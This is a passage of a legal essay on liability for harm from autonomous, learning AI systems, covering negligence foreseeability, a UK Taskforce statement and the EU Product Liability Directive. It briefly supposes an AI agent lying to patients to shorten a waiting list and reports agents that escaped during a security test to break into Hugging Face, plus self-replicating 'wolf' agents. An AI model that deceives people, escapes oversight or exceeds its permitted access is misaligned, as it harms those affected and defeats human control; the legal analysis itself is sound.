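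Abungu's example is a hospital that uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill heart patient a low priority, and the patient dies. He does not say why the agent did this, so suppose it used to rank patients by urgency alone. After some months it finds in the hospital's records that heart operations often overrun and delay the operations after them, so it saves a note to schedule heart operations last. One day surgery runs late, the operating room closes before the patient's operation, and the patient dies overnight. Whether anyone could have foreseen this depends on how specifically it is described.

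| Description of what happened | Could a reasonable developer have expected it? |
|---|---|
| The agent noticed that heart operations overrun, moved them to the end of the day, and left this patient without a slot when the list ran late | Almost certainly not |
| The agent postponed an urgent patient to make the schedule more efficient | Yes, because scheduling involves weighing urgency against efficiency |
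| A scheduling error harmed a patient | Yes |
| Software caused harm | Yes, but the same is true of almost any software |

All four descriptions are true. The developer's lawyers would argue for the most detailed one, and the family's lawyers for a broader one. On the reasoning in *Hughes*, the family has the better case because the note about overrunning operations, like the explosion, led to an ordinary kind of harm in an unusual way.

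Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, applies this reasoning to AI in general. Many legal scholars argue that negligence law cannot handle AI because nobody can predict what it will do. He thinks they exaggerate how new the problem is. Developers and deployers know that a system that reads scans will misread some of them and that self-driving cars will sometimes crash, and he thinks this makes the harm foreseeable enough for negligence law to apply.

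Herbosch judges how much care is enough by a test named after the American judge Learned Hand. Roughly, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a nurse could check every postponement of an urgent patient for $30,000 a year, and this would prevent one death every 50 years. If a court values that death at $5 million, the check prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year, so omitting it is careless. The calculation requires the probability and size of the harm but not its mechanism, so the kind of statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed is enough to show carelessness.

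### Unpredictability as a design decision

If courts judge foreseeability by kind, a developer could be liable for a system's departure from its earlier methods. Abungu also argues that courts should favour the injured person when foreseeability is in doubt, because the unpredictability results from what he calls the developer's "abstraction choices".

In engineering, abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. Abungu borrows an example from Andrew Selbst and two colleagues, in which the designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output. The designer defines the problem so that it excludes where the water and beans come from. Every such definition leaves something out, and the designer decides what to leave out.

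He applies this to two features of modern AI. One is opacity. Developers build on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, because these are more accurate and more capable than simpler models. They could instead use decision trees, explicit rules or small networks, which are easier to inspect. The other feature is autonomy. Developers who use reinforcement learning give up the ability to specify what the system will do in each situation. In both cases, developers give up predictability to get better performance.

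Abungu considers three objections. The first is that deep learning is unpredictable by nature. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, since developers could still reduce the unpredictability by defining their problems less narrowly, and ignoring a known risk is a choice. The second is that AI companies have not ignored the problem, because they spend heavily on research into how their models work. He replies that the companies put performance first and then use this research to try to fix the opacity. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but American courts have long held that an entire industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

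The reply to the first objection is the least convincing. A decision tree cannot read a consultant's letter or negotiate a new date with a patient, so for many tasks given to agents, the realistic alternative to an opaque system is no system. Developers could still choose to build nothing, but it is much harder to call their decision to build a system careless. The argument works better in the case of the heart patient. Ordinary software can schedule operations by fixed rules, and the developer could have kept the agent but forbidden it to postpone anyone a doctor had marked as critical, so the lack of such a rule was someone's decision.

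Abungu also points out that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct made evidence hard to obtain. He cites *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a California motel pool with nobody watching. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. Because a lifeguard would also have been a witness, the court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. The case could support a similar rule for AI developers, but it involved a breach of safety law, and developers do not usually break a law by choosing a neural network.

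### Duty, breach and proximate cause

An American negligence claim has much the same elements as an English one. Foreseeability can matter at three stages: duty, breach (whether the defendant fell short of reasonable care) and proximate cause (whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury). Abungu makes a separate proposal for each stage, all limited to claims against developers for personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents.

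| Stage | Who usually decides | Role of foreseeability | Abungu's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Varies by state, from none to a detailed review of the facts | Treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable |
| Breach | Jury | Would a reasonable person have expected a risk of harm? | No change |
| Proximate cause | Jury | Was the injury of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk? | No change |

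Courts have disagreed since *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928) about whether foreseeability is part of duty or of proximate cause. A railway guard dislodged a passenger's package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing where she was. In dissent, Judge Andrews thought everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else, and that a jury should consider foreseeability when it decides proximate cause.

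Abungu reports that Oregon in effect presumes a duty. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume one too, but will set it aside for strong reasons of public policy. New York courts examine the circumstances of each case. He would keep Oregon's approach and allow policy exceptions elsewhere only in extraordinary situations, such as a threat to national security. Courts that now examine each case would use the broad category in the table.

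The outcome for the heart patient's family could depend on which state's law applies. Under the detailed approach, the developer can argue that the death came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. If the judge agrees, the case ends before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether an agent's malfunction, misalignment or misuse had injured someone, and the jury would then decide whether the developer had been careful. He notes that Kentucky moved to a more general approach to duty largely because its judges had dismissed too many claims early.

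He leaves breach and proximate cause alone because juries already consider the particular facts there, and he thinks both sides get a fair hearing. That is doubtful for proximate cause, where, by his own account, a claim can fail if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer could therefore lose the argument about the overrunning operations before the judge and make it again to the jury.

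*Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (Weil, 2024) summarises a longer law review article on this later stage. According to Abungu, the article describes some AI failures as fairly predictable, but says that complex alignment failures and malicious misuse make foreseeability very uncertain. The article proposes that courts find proximate cause whenever a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. The two proposals fit together because Abungu's would get the family to a jury, and Weil's would stop the jury from rejecting the claim merely because the death came about in a strange way. Herbosch sees less need for reform because he thinks the existing test already depends on the category of harm.

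Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who both defend a strong role for negligence law, object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that people cannot take precautions against something they cannot foresee, so liability for it does not make anyone safer. Abungu replies that the courts in question still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause. He adds that compensation is worthwhile in itself and that developers might respond to liability by choosing more transparent designs.

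### What English law would probably do

English courts have decided very few cases about harm from AI, so the best guide is the July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce concludes that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons, adds that much depends on what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

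This is foreseeability by kind, but the wording refers to the kind of act, not the kind of harm. The distinction hardly matters for the heart patient, since postponing an urgent operation is a foreseeable act and death from delay is a foreseeable harm. It matters more for Matthias's galloping robot dog. Injury to a child was foreseeable, but Sony could argue that galloping was not a foreseeable kind of act for a robot designed to walk. A court that followed *Hughes* would probably reject this argument.

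The Taskforce also addresses Karnow's idea that a system's own decisions might break the link between its developer and the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child. When an adult's carelessness leads a child to do something harmful, the child's act does not usually relieve the adult of liability, even if it was deliberate.

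According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce compares deliberate misuse by an adult to a stabbing, for which the knife's maker is not normally liable. A developer or deployer would be liable for a criminal's misuse only if the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

Companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, are less likely to be liable than careless users or the makers of narrowly targeted applications. Freshfields explains that others may use a general model in ways that its developer could not foresee or that nobody tested adequately. This fits awkwardly with Abungu's argument. If the hospital's agent runs on another company's language model, that company made many of the choices that led to the opacity, but the maker of the scheduling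 product is more likely to be sued.

**An employer can't be vicariously liable for a machine.** Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's legal wrong, as when a hospital pays for a clerk's careless mistake. An AI system cannot commit such a wrong because it is not a legal person. This could leave patients worse off when an AI agent replaces a clerk. If a clerk carelessly postpones an urgent operation, the hospital pays even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent does the same, the patient's family has to find a human who was careless or some other ground for the claim.

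A patient harmed in a hospital usually has another ground for a claim. Some organisations owe duties that they cannot pass on to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to its patients and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. The Taskforce gives the example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this applies even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the tool to be used. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that the trust can then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

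These duties are rare, and it is not clear how they apply when everybody was careful. Under the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), an organisation is liable for the negligence of a contractor to whom it has handed part of its work. If the scheduling agent's developer took every reasonable precaution, the hospital could argue that it is not liable because the developer was not negligent. When nobody was at fault and no other rule applies, the person who suffered the loss bears it. Freshfields reports that the Taskforce accepts this.

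Although the statement does not bind any court, Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and to find it persuasive.

### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

The Taskforce cites *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2's software traded automatically. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price for when there was too little data, and the software offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system then made some of its customers buy at that price. The next day Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

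Quoine argued that its customers had bought by mistake. This defence depended largely on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, but programs had made the trades with no human involved at either company. Most of the judges held that the court should look at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 when data ran short, not to exploit other people's errors, so the contracts stood. Lord Mance dissented, and would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

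The software in *Quoine* was deterministic. It always did the same thing with the same inputs, so its programmer could have worked out in advance what it would do. The developer of a learning system often can't do this. The trial judge left open whether the same approach would apply to a machine that could be said to have a mind of its own. Mandagere reports that, where a system's method came from machine learning, the Taskforce expects courts to look at the data people gave it and how they tested its outputs.

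*Quoine* concerned a rule of contract law in which actual knowledge mattered. Applying the same approach to negligence would have the bad effect of making developers safer from liability the less they knew about their systems. In negligence, however, it is enough that a reasonable person would have known. The scheduling agent's developer could not defend itself by saying it did not know that heart operations were moving to the end of the day, if a reasonable developer would have tested for such changes.

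### California removes one defence

California has ruled out part of the argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm.

The law still allows defendants to raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. If the heart patient had died in California, the developer could not rely solely on the claim that the agent decided this by itself. But it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the agent's new method, and the court would have to choose among the same descriptions as before. The statute therefore blocks the crudest version of Matthias's argument but does not settle how general the description should be.

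### What should the developer have done?

Even if a court accepts that the patient's death was foreseeable, the family has to show that the developer was careless. Weil considers this extremely difficult under American law because claimants have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. They cannot simply argue that the developer should not have built or released the system. This weakens Abungu's argument in cases where the only alternative to an unpredictable system was no system.

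Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict the way the system failed. This seems to conflict with the Taskforce's emphasis on the kind of act, but the two can be reconciled, because a programmer may know that a scheduling system could delay an urgent patient without knowing which of its many possible faults to fix.

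Some precautions work whatever causes the agent to act as it does. A rule against postponing any patient marked as critical without a doctor's approval would have stopped the agent whether the cause was overrunning operations, a mistyped date or something nobody has thought of. The developer needed to know only which outcome to prevent, and hospitals knew long before AI that delaying critical patients is dangerous. Karnow's objection that people learn which rules they need only after an accident is therefore weak here. It is stronger for an agent with a broad task and many tools, because nobody can list every outcome it should avoid.

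*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) also defends negligence as the main way to deal with general-purpose models, but would make carelessness easier to prove by borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability law. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, or behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. The heart patient's family would probably qualify, because a hospital is entitled to expect that scheduling software will not push a dying patient down the list. The developer could still try to convince the jury that it had been careful.

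The hospital's own conduct matters too. Herbosch argues that when nobody can check an agent's individual decisions, courts should look at the decision to use the agent and to keep using it. Where an agent adopts a radically new method that the deployer cannot assess, he asks whether going along with it was careless in the circumstances. The hospital's staff might share the liability if they had noticed heart operations moving into the evening and let it continue, but they would be much harder to blame if each day's list looked normal. Herbosch also expects developers to keep accurate records of how their agents perform, especially if the agents go on learning or receive updates.

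### How broad a description can be

Any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough. Abungu's category includes any injury to anyone from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction, and it is difficult to think of an injury by an agent that falls outside it. He accepts this because a developer that owes a duty can still avoid liability by showing that it was careful. That is a fair answer about duty. But if courts described the harm just as broadly when deciding proximate cause, a careless developer would be liable for even the most bizarre consequences, which the foreseeability requirement is supposed to prevent.

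Judges have no formula for deciding how generally to describe an accident. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, which the English Court of Appeal decided within about a year of *Hughes*, a worker knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the heat caused a chemical reaction in the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. He lost because the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The boy in *Hughes* was also burned, and he won even though the explosion in his case was no more foreseeable than the eruption. A developer defending a claim over a system's strange departure from its earlier methods would cite *Doughty*.

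One way to limit the description is to ask what made the developer's conduct careless. If the mistake was to let the agent reorder urgent patients without a doctor's approval, the danger was that someone would be harmed by waiting, and the patient's death fits that description. Suppose instead that the agent sent a cleaner to an operating room at an unusual hour, and the cleaner slipped on the stairs. That injury also involves a scheduling error, but it is unrelated to the danger of making urgent patients wait.

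New kinds of harm are a more serious problem for this approach. Herbosch concedes that strong AI, meaning AI with general abilities like a human's, might behave so unexpectedly that nobody could foresee even the category of harm. In 2025 he considered this a future problem, because he thought existing systems were limited to specific tasks and therefore to familiar kinds of harm. Ramakrishnan describes foundation models as among the most general-purpose technologies ever, and notes that they increasingly act as agents. An agent that can schedule operations may also be able to write to patients, buy supplies and run its own programs, and each ability adds possible harms that a reasonable developer of scheduling software might not consider.

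Suppose the hospital tells the agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent emails patients false warnings about their operations so that some of them withdraw. Courts judge developers by what they knew or should have known at the time. The first patients harmed may find it hard to show that the developer should have expected this, and so may go uncompensated. Patients harmed after the first incident became public would have a much easier case.

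Ramakrishnan would narrow this gap by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. This could cover scheduling software that lies to patients about their treatment, since such lying is a familiar wrong even if the software has never done it before. But many departures neither resemble a serious wrong nor injure anyone physically. The customers whose booking agent switched to non-refundable rooms may have a claim in contract. The job applicants whom an updated tool ranked lower usually have no contract with its vendor, and negligence law often does not compensate purely financial loss, so they would probably have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law.

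## The view that the maker should pay without proof of fault

Negligence law leaves some victims without compensation when the developer was careful, even if courts define foreseeable harm broadly. Supporters of strict liability think the developer should pay anyway. They argue that it chose to sell a machine that can behave unexpectedly, and that whoever profits when this behavior is useful should also pay for the harm it causes.

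This is the principle about benefits and burdens that Marino and Tamburrini took from older law. It places the loss on whichever of the two parties is better able to bear it, even if neither is at fault. Suppose a company sells 200,000 toy robots, and ten of them each injure a child at a cost of €30,000. The company can recover the total by adding €1.50 to the price of each robot, whereas each family would otherwise face a €30,000 bill. The families also don't have to identify a precaution that the company should have taken, which Weil considers extremely difficult in American negligence claims.

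### Wild animals, tame animals and AI agents

Long before computers existed, courts dealt with property that moves and learns. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal such as a bear pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The keeper of a tame animal such as a dog is strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is dangerous. The Animals Act 1971 now contains England's version of both rules.

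Neither the liability rule for tame animals nor the one for wild animals fits a learning system neatly. If the law treated the system as tame, the first person hurt by each departure would have to prove carelessness to be compensated, because nobody yet knew of the dangerous habit. If the law treated it as wild, that person would be compensated without such proof. But the rule for wild animals is based on how badly an animal such as a bear can hurt people, and a spam filter that unpredictably changes its method can't cause that kind of injury.

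Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the "canine agentic framework", a Harvard proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. The framework borrows its categories from medieval English animal law and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation answers for them.

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody clearly does |
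|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business owners wrong legal advice | Fox: an open-source language model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or controls a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents without human oversight |

The owner of a Pomeranian has to correct its mistakes and compensate people for them. The same applies to a pit bull, which also needs closer regulation. The creator of a fox might be liable only for malice or extreme carelessness. Liability may be little use against wolves, because there may be nobody to sue.

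Departures make this classification harder to apply, because a system can later change category. Farrar gives the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an early version of the wolf scenario. But the agents responsible came from OpenAI, a company that anyone can find and sue, so they fit the pit bull category until they escaped.

Animal law holds the keeper liable rather than the breeder. If the same rule applied to a toy robot that injured a family's child, her parents would be liable as its keepers, and the rule would give her no compensation from outside the household. European product liability law instead places liability first on the maker.

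### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older products. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive, so the European Union published a correction in May 2026.

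Member states must write a directive into their own law. Its articles contain the rules, and the numbered recitals before them explain the reasons. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to recital 2, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

Software is now a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also excludes mere information, which is hard to distinguish from a product in the case of chatbots. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, gives the example of a feverish user who asks a chatbot for medical advice. The phone's maker would not be liable, and he regards the chatbot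 itself as a contentious case because it is an online service that does not determine whether any physical product is safe. However, Recital 13 expressly includes software supplied as an online service, so the chatbot's developer would do better to argue that the bad advice was information.

### A toy robot that learns to run

Matthias's robot dog, which injured a child after it learned to gallop, can be used to test these rules. Suppose a company launches a similar toy in Germany in March 2027. The robot learns by trial and error to cross a room using less battery power, and the company can send it updates over the internet. In November, despite the company's careful testing, one robot develops a fast, bounding gait that nobody at the company expected. It runs into a four-year-old girl and breaks her arm.

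Her family does not have to prove carelessness, but Article 10(1) still requires them to prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. They can sue the robot's maker and, if another firm supplied defective learning software, that firm too, each for the full amount. If the maker is outside the Union, its importer and its authorised representative are also liable. A shop becomes liable if the family cannot identify any of these companies and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of their request.

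Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale (Article 7(2)(c)). Recital 32 is more forceful. Under it, a company that designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should be liable for any harm that this behaviour causes.

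Taken literally, recital 32 would make the company pay for every injury that results from learning, but the binding article treats learning as only one circumstance among several. The family therefore has to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a toy not to hit a small child hard enough to break a bone, which should not be difficult. A warning on the box would not protect the company from liability, because under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers.

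Scholars disagree about how to judge less obvious cases. Izquierdo Grau reports that Atienza Navarro would compare the product's risk with that of a human doing the same activity, and would expect the product to be substantially safer. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro would ask whether a reasonable alternative would have let the manufacturer avoid or reduce the unpredictable behaviour. The human comparison works for a self-driving car, but it can't be applied to the toy because no human does the toy's job.

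Looking for an alternative works better, because a speed limit in the motor controller would still have let the robot learn any gait below running pace. It also brings the case closer to negligence, because the family again has to find a missing precaution. They are still better off than in a negligence claim if they do not have to show that a reasonable company would have thought of the precaution in time.

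Izquierdo Grau would apply Article 7(2)(c) only to generative AI, which he takes to be the kind that keeps learning after release. This misunderstands the technology, because many generative models have fixed weights when in use, and a robot that improves its gait by trial and error need not be generative. The provision's wording does not require such a limit.

The company knows far more about the software than the family does, so two articles help the family prove its claim. If the family can show that the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets it obtain relevant evidence from the company, including documents the company must compile specially. Article 10 then lets the family rely on several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut.

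| What has happened or what the family shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company has failed to disclose relevant evidence | The robot was defective |
| The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The robot was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use | The robot was defective |
| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
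| Proof is excessively difficult, for example for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions is a poor fit for systems that depart from their earlier methods. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes, whereas the robot was doing what it had learned to do, and doing it well by the measure it used. The presumption about excessive difficulty looks more useful, because recital 48 mentions machine learning and claimants who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The girl's family may not need it to prove causation, since anyone in the room could see what broke her arm. It would help more in a case where a hospital's ward monitor raised an alarm late and the patient might have died anyway.

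Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The company would point out that when its robot left the factory, it could only walk. But Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control, and under Article 4(5) a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. Recital 50 expressly includes machine-learning algorithms. The defence fails because the company could have sent every robot a speed limit.

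Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can modify a product so substantially that it should be treated as newly supplied on the date of the change. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4(18) only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, was not foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment, and alters the hazard or increases the risk. For example, a walking toy that starts to run probably meets this test.

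This matters mainly because liability normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Such a modification may also bring an older product under the directive. If a robot sold in 2025 learned to run in 2027, a family could argue that it became a new product that year, after the directive began to apply.

Under this definition, a company whose risk assessment mentioned running can deny that running was a substantial modification, and so keep the original time limit. The same assessment, however, would help the family show that the danger was discoverable. The AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. Under *Recital 128*, changes that a system learns do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and the original conformity assessment covered them.

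Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed ten-year limit is poorly suited to products that keep changing. The European Law Institute, a research organisation, proposed relaxing it for some harm caused by machine learning, but the legislators did not adopt the idea. He accepts that ten years may be long enough in practice because products become obsolete quickly.

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is also liable as its manufacturer. Marija Ampovska applies this to hospitals and health professionals, who might see themselves only as users of medical AI. A hospital that retrained a diagnostic model on its own patients could therefore become strictly liable as the manufacturer of the retrained model.

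### A robot that its maker cannot reach

If the robot has no internet connection and does all its learning on its own hardware, the company cannot correct it after sale, and the outcome is less certain. Izquierdo Grau treats control as decisive because a maker that keeps control can still correct what the product has learned. On that reasoning, the company can fairly argue that the dangerous gait arose after the robot left its control.

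The family could reply that recital 50 treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it, and that this company supplied the learning program. That is a natural reading of the sentence, but it is too broad. Almost any program a manufacturer puts into a product would stay within its control for ever, and the reference in Article 4(5) to the ability to send updates would hardly be needed.

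Their better reply is that the defect existed on the day of sale, because the robot left the factory with a program that could find new gaits and nothing to stop it from finding a dangerous one. The running only revealed the defect. This argument does not depend on any control after sale, and it fits recital 32, which is about how the manufacturer designed the product. A court would probably accept it for a toy because a speed limit is simple. The court would have more trouble with an offline artificial leg that adapts to its wearer's stride, since the wearer may need to run.

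### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company that can't show the defect came later may still be able to rely on the development risk defence. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development risks defence in the digital age*, calls this one of the pillars of product liability law.

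The defence is narrower than a plea of reasonable care. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. The article makes no exception for defects that could be discovered only at great expense. If running 50 robots in furnished rooms for a month would have revealed the new gait, the company cannot rely on the defence merely because no other toy maker tests so thoroughly.

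Whether the defence applies depends largely on how generally a court describes the defect, as with foreseeability in negligence. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that a robot with a worn battery would learn this exact gait on this carpet. But engineers have long known that trial-and-error learning finds unexpected ways to raise a score, and a robot that can learn to move may learn dangerous movements. Courts have good reason to prefer the broader description, because if the exact change had to be discoverable, makers could use the defence for many of the departures that recital 32 was written to cover.

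The defence also depends on the date used to judge what the company could have known. Suppose other owners complain in September that their robots have started to run. By November the company can easily discover the problem, even if nobody could have found it in March. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product was placed on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, so the company has some basis for arguing that March is the relevant date. But Recital 52 refers only to the period of control. If courts follow the recital, the defence becomes less useful the longer a company can send updates.

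The directive does not guarantee the defence. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude it, provided they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence. Hungary restricts it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. So if the new gait was undiscoverable, a child would receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

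### The losses that strict liability leaves out

Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The girl can claim for her medical treatment, for broken glasses and, where national law allows it, for her pain. Her parents cannot use the directive to recover the price of the robot. Property used exclusively for work is also excluded, and companies have no claim of their own.

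Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination when they occur alone. The customers whose booking agent switched to non-refundable rooms therefore get nothing under the directive, and neither do the job applicants whom an updated tool ranked lower. If the heart patient had died in a member state, the family could have sued the maker of the scheduling software without proving that the maker was careless. The directive protects people well against departures that cause physical injury, but much AI software sorts, recommends, writes and buys, and most of its mistakes cause no such injury.

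### National laws in place by the deadline

All 27 member states must pass the necessary laws by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Another 12 had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

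Germany has since also put the directive into national law. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. By 4 December, Austria had put a draft out for consultation but had no government bill before parliament. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another until national law gives effect to it. A child injured in a state that is late may therefore have to rely on the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

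*Transposition Time*, by the law firm CMS, notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU. England keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Medical software that isn't supplied as part of a physical product could therefore come under strict liability in Belfast but probably not in Liverpool.

The national laws will also differ in wording. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger one of the presumptions, and Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes the presumptions as claimant-friendly even in their original form.

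### The withdrawn directive and the debate of October 2026

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to connect to harm in claims under national law without introducing strict liability. It would have given claimants access to evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. That could have helped people with losses outside the product liability rules, such as the job applicants. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify European law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

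The European Parliament debated the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called it a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force.

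Van Sparrentak has identified a gap. The July break-in happened during a security test, and the directive applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. The victim was also a company, and companies cannot claim under the directive. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the Parliament thought such incidents had exposed gaps in the protection of people and businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

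She may be right about prevention, but the AI Act does not itself give an injured person a right to damages. It can still help that person indirectly. If a developer breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements and the harm is of the kind the requirement was meant to prevent, Article 10 of the product liability directive lets a court presume that the product was defective.

According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman heads OpenAI, the company behind the break-in, and his idea is similar to van Sparrentak's.

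### The best case against strict liability

The argument that a maker can spread its losses depends on the maker having many customers. A company with 200,000 buyers can cover a €30,000 injury by charging each of them 15 cents, but a self-employed developer with 200 buyers would need €150 from each. Januschewsky, who builds software in Austria and is about to release an email application, thinks the directive matters more to small firms than the AI Act does. Under Article 15 of the directive, these firms cannot limit their liability to victims by contract, and member states may not cap it.

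Small firms can buy insurance, but insurers face the same difficulty as Karnow's Registry if a product's risk changes after they set the premium. The limits on recoverable damage reduce the problem considerably. An email program is unlikely to injure anyone, so the most likely claim against its developer would be over lost private messages. A one-person company that makes learning toys has much more reason to worry.

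A deeper objection is that learning also prevents harm, and a maker that pays for new injuries receives nothing for those it prevents. The hospital's updated diagnostic model shows how this could go wrong. The old model made 500 errors. The update corrected 250 of them and introduced 150 new ones, leaving 400. Suppose each error costs a patient €10,000. If the developer paid for all of them, its bill would fall from €5 million to €4 million as patients became safer, which seems fair.

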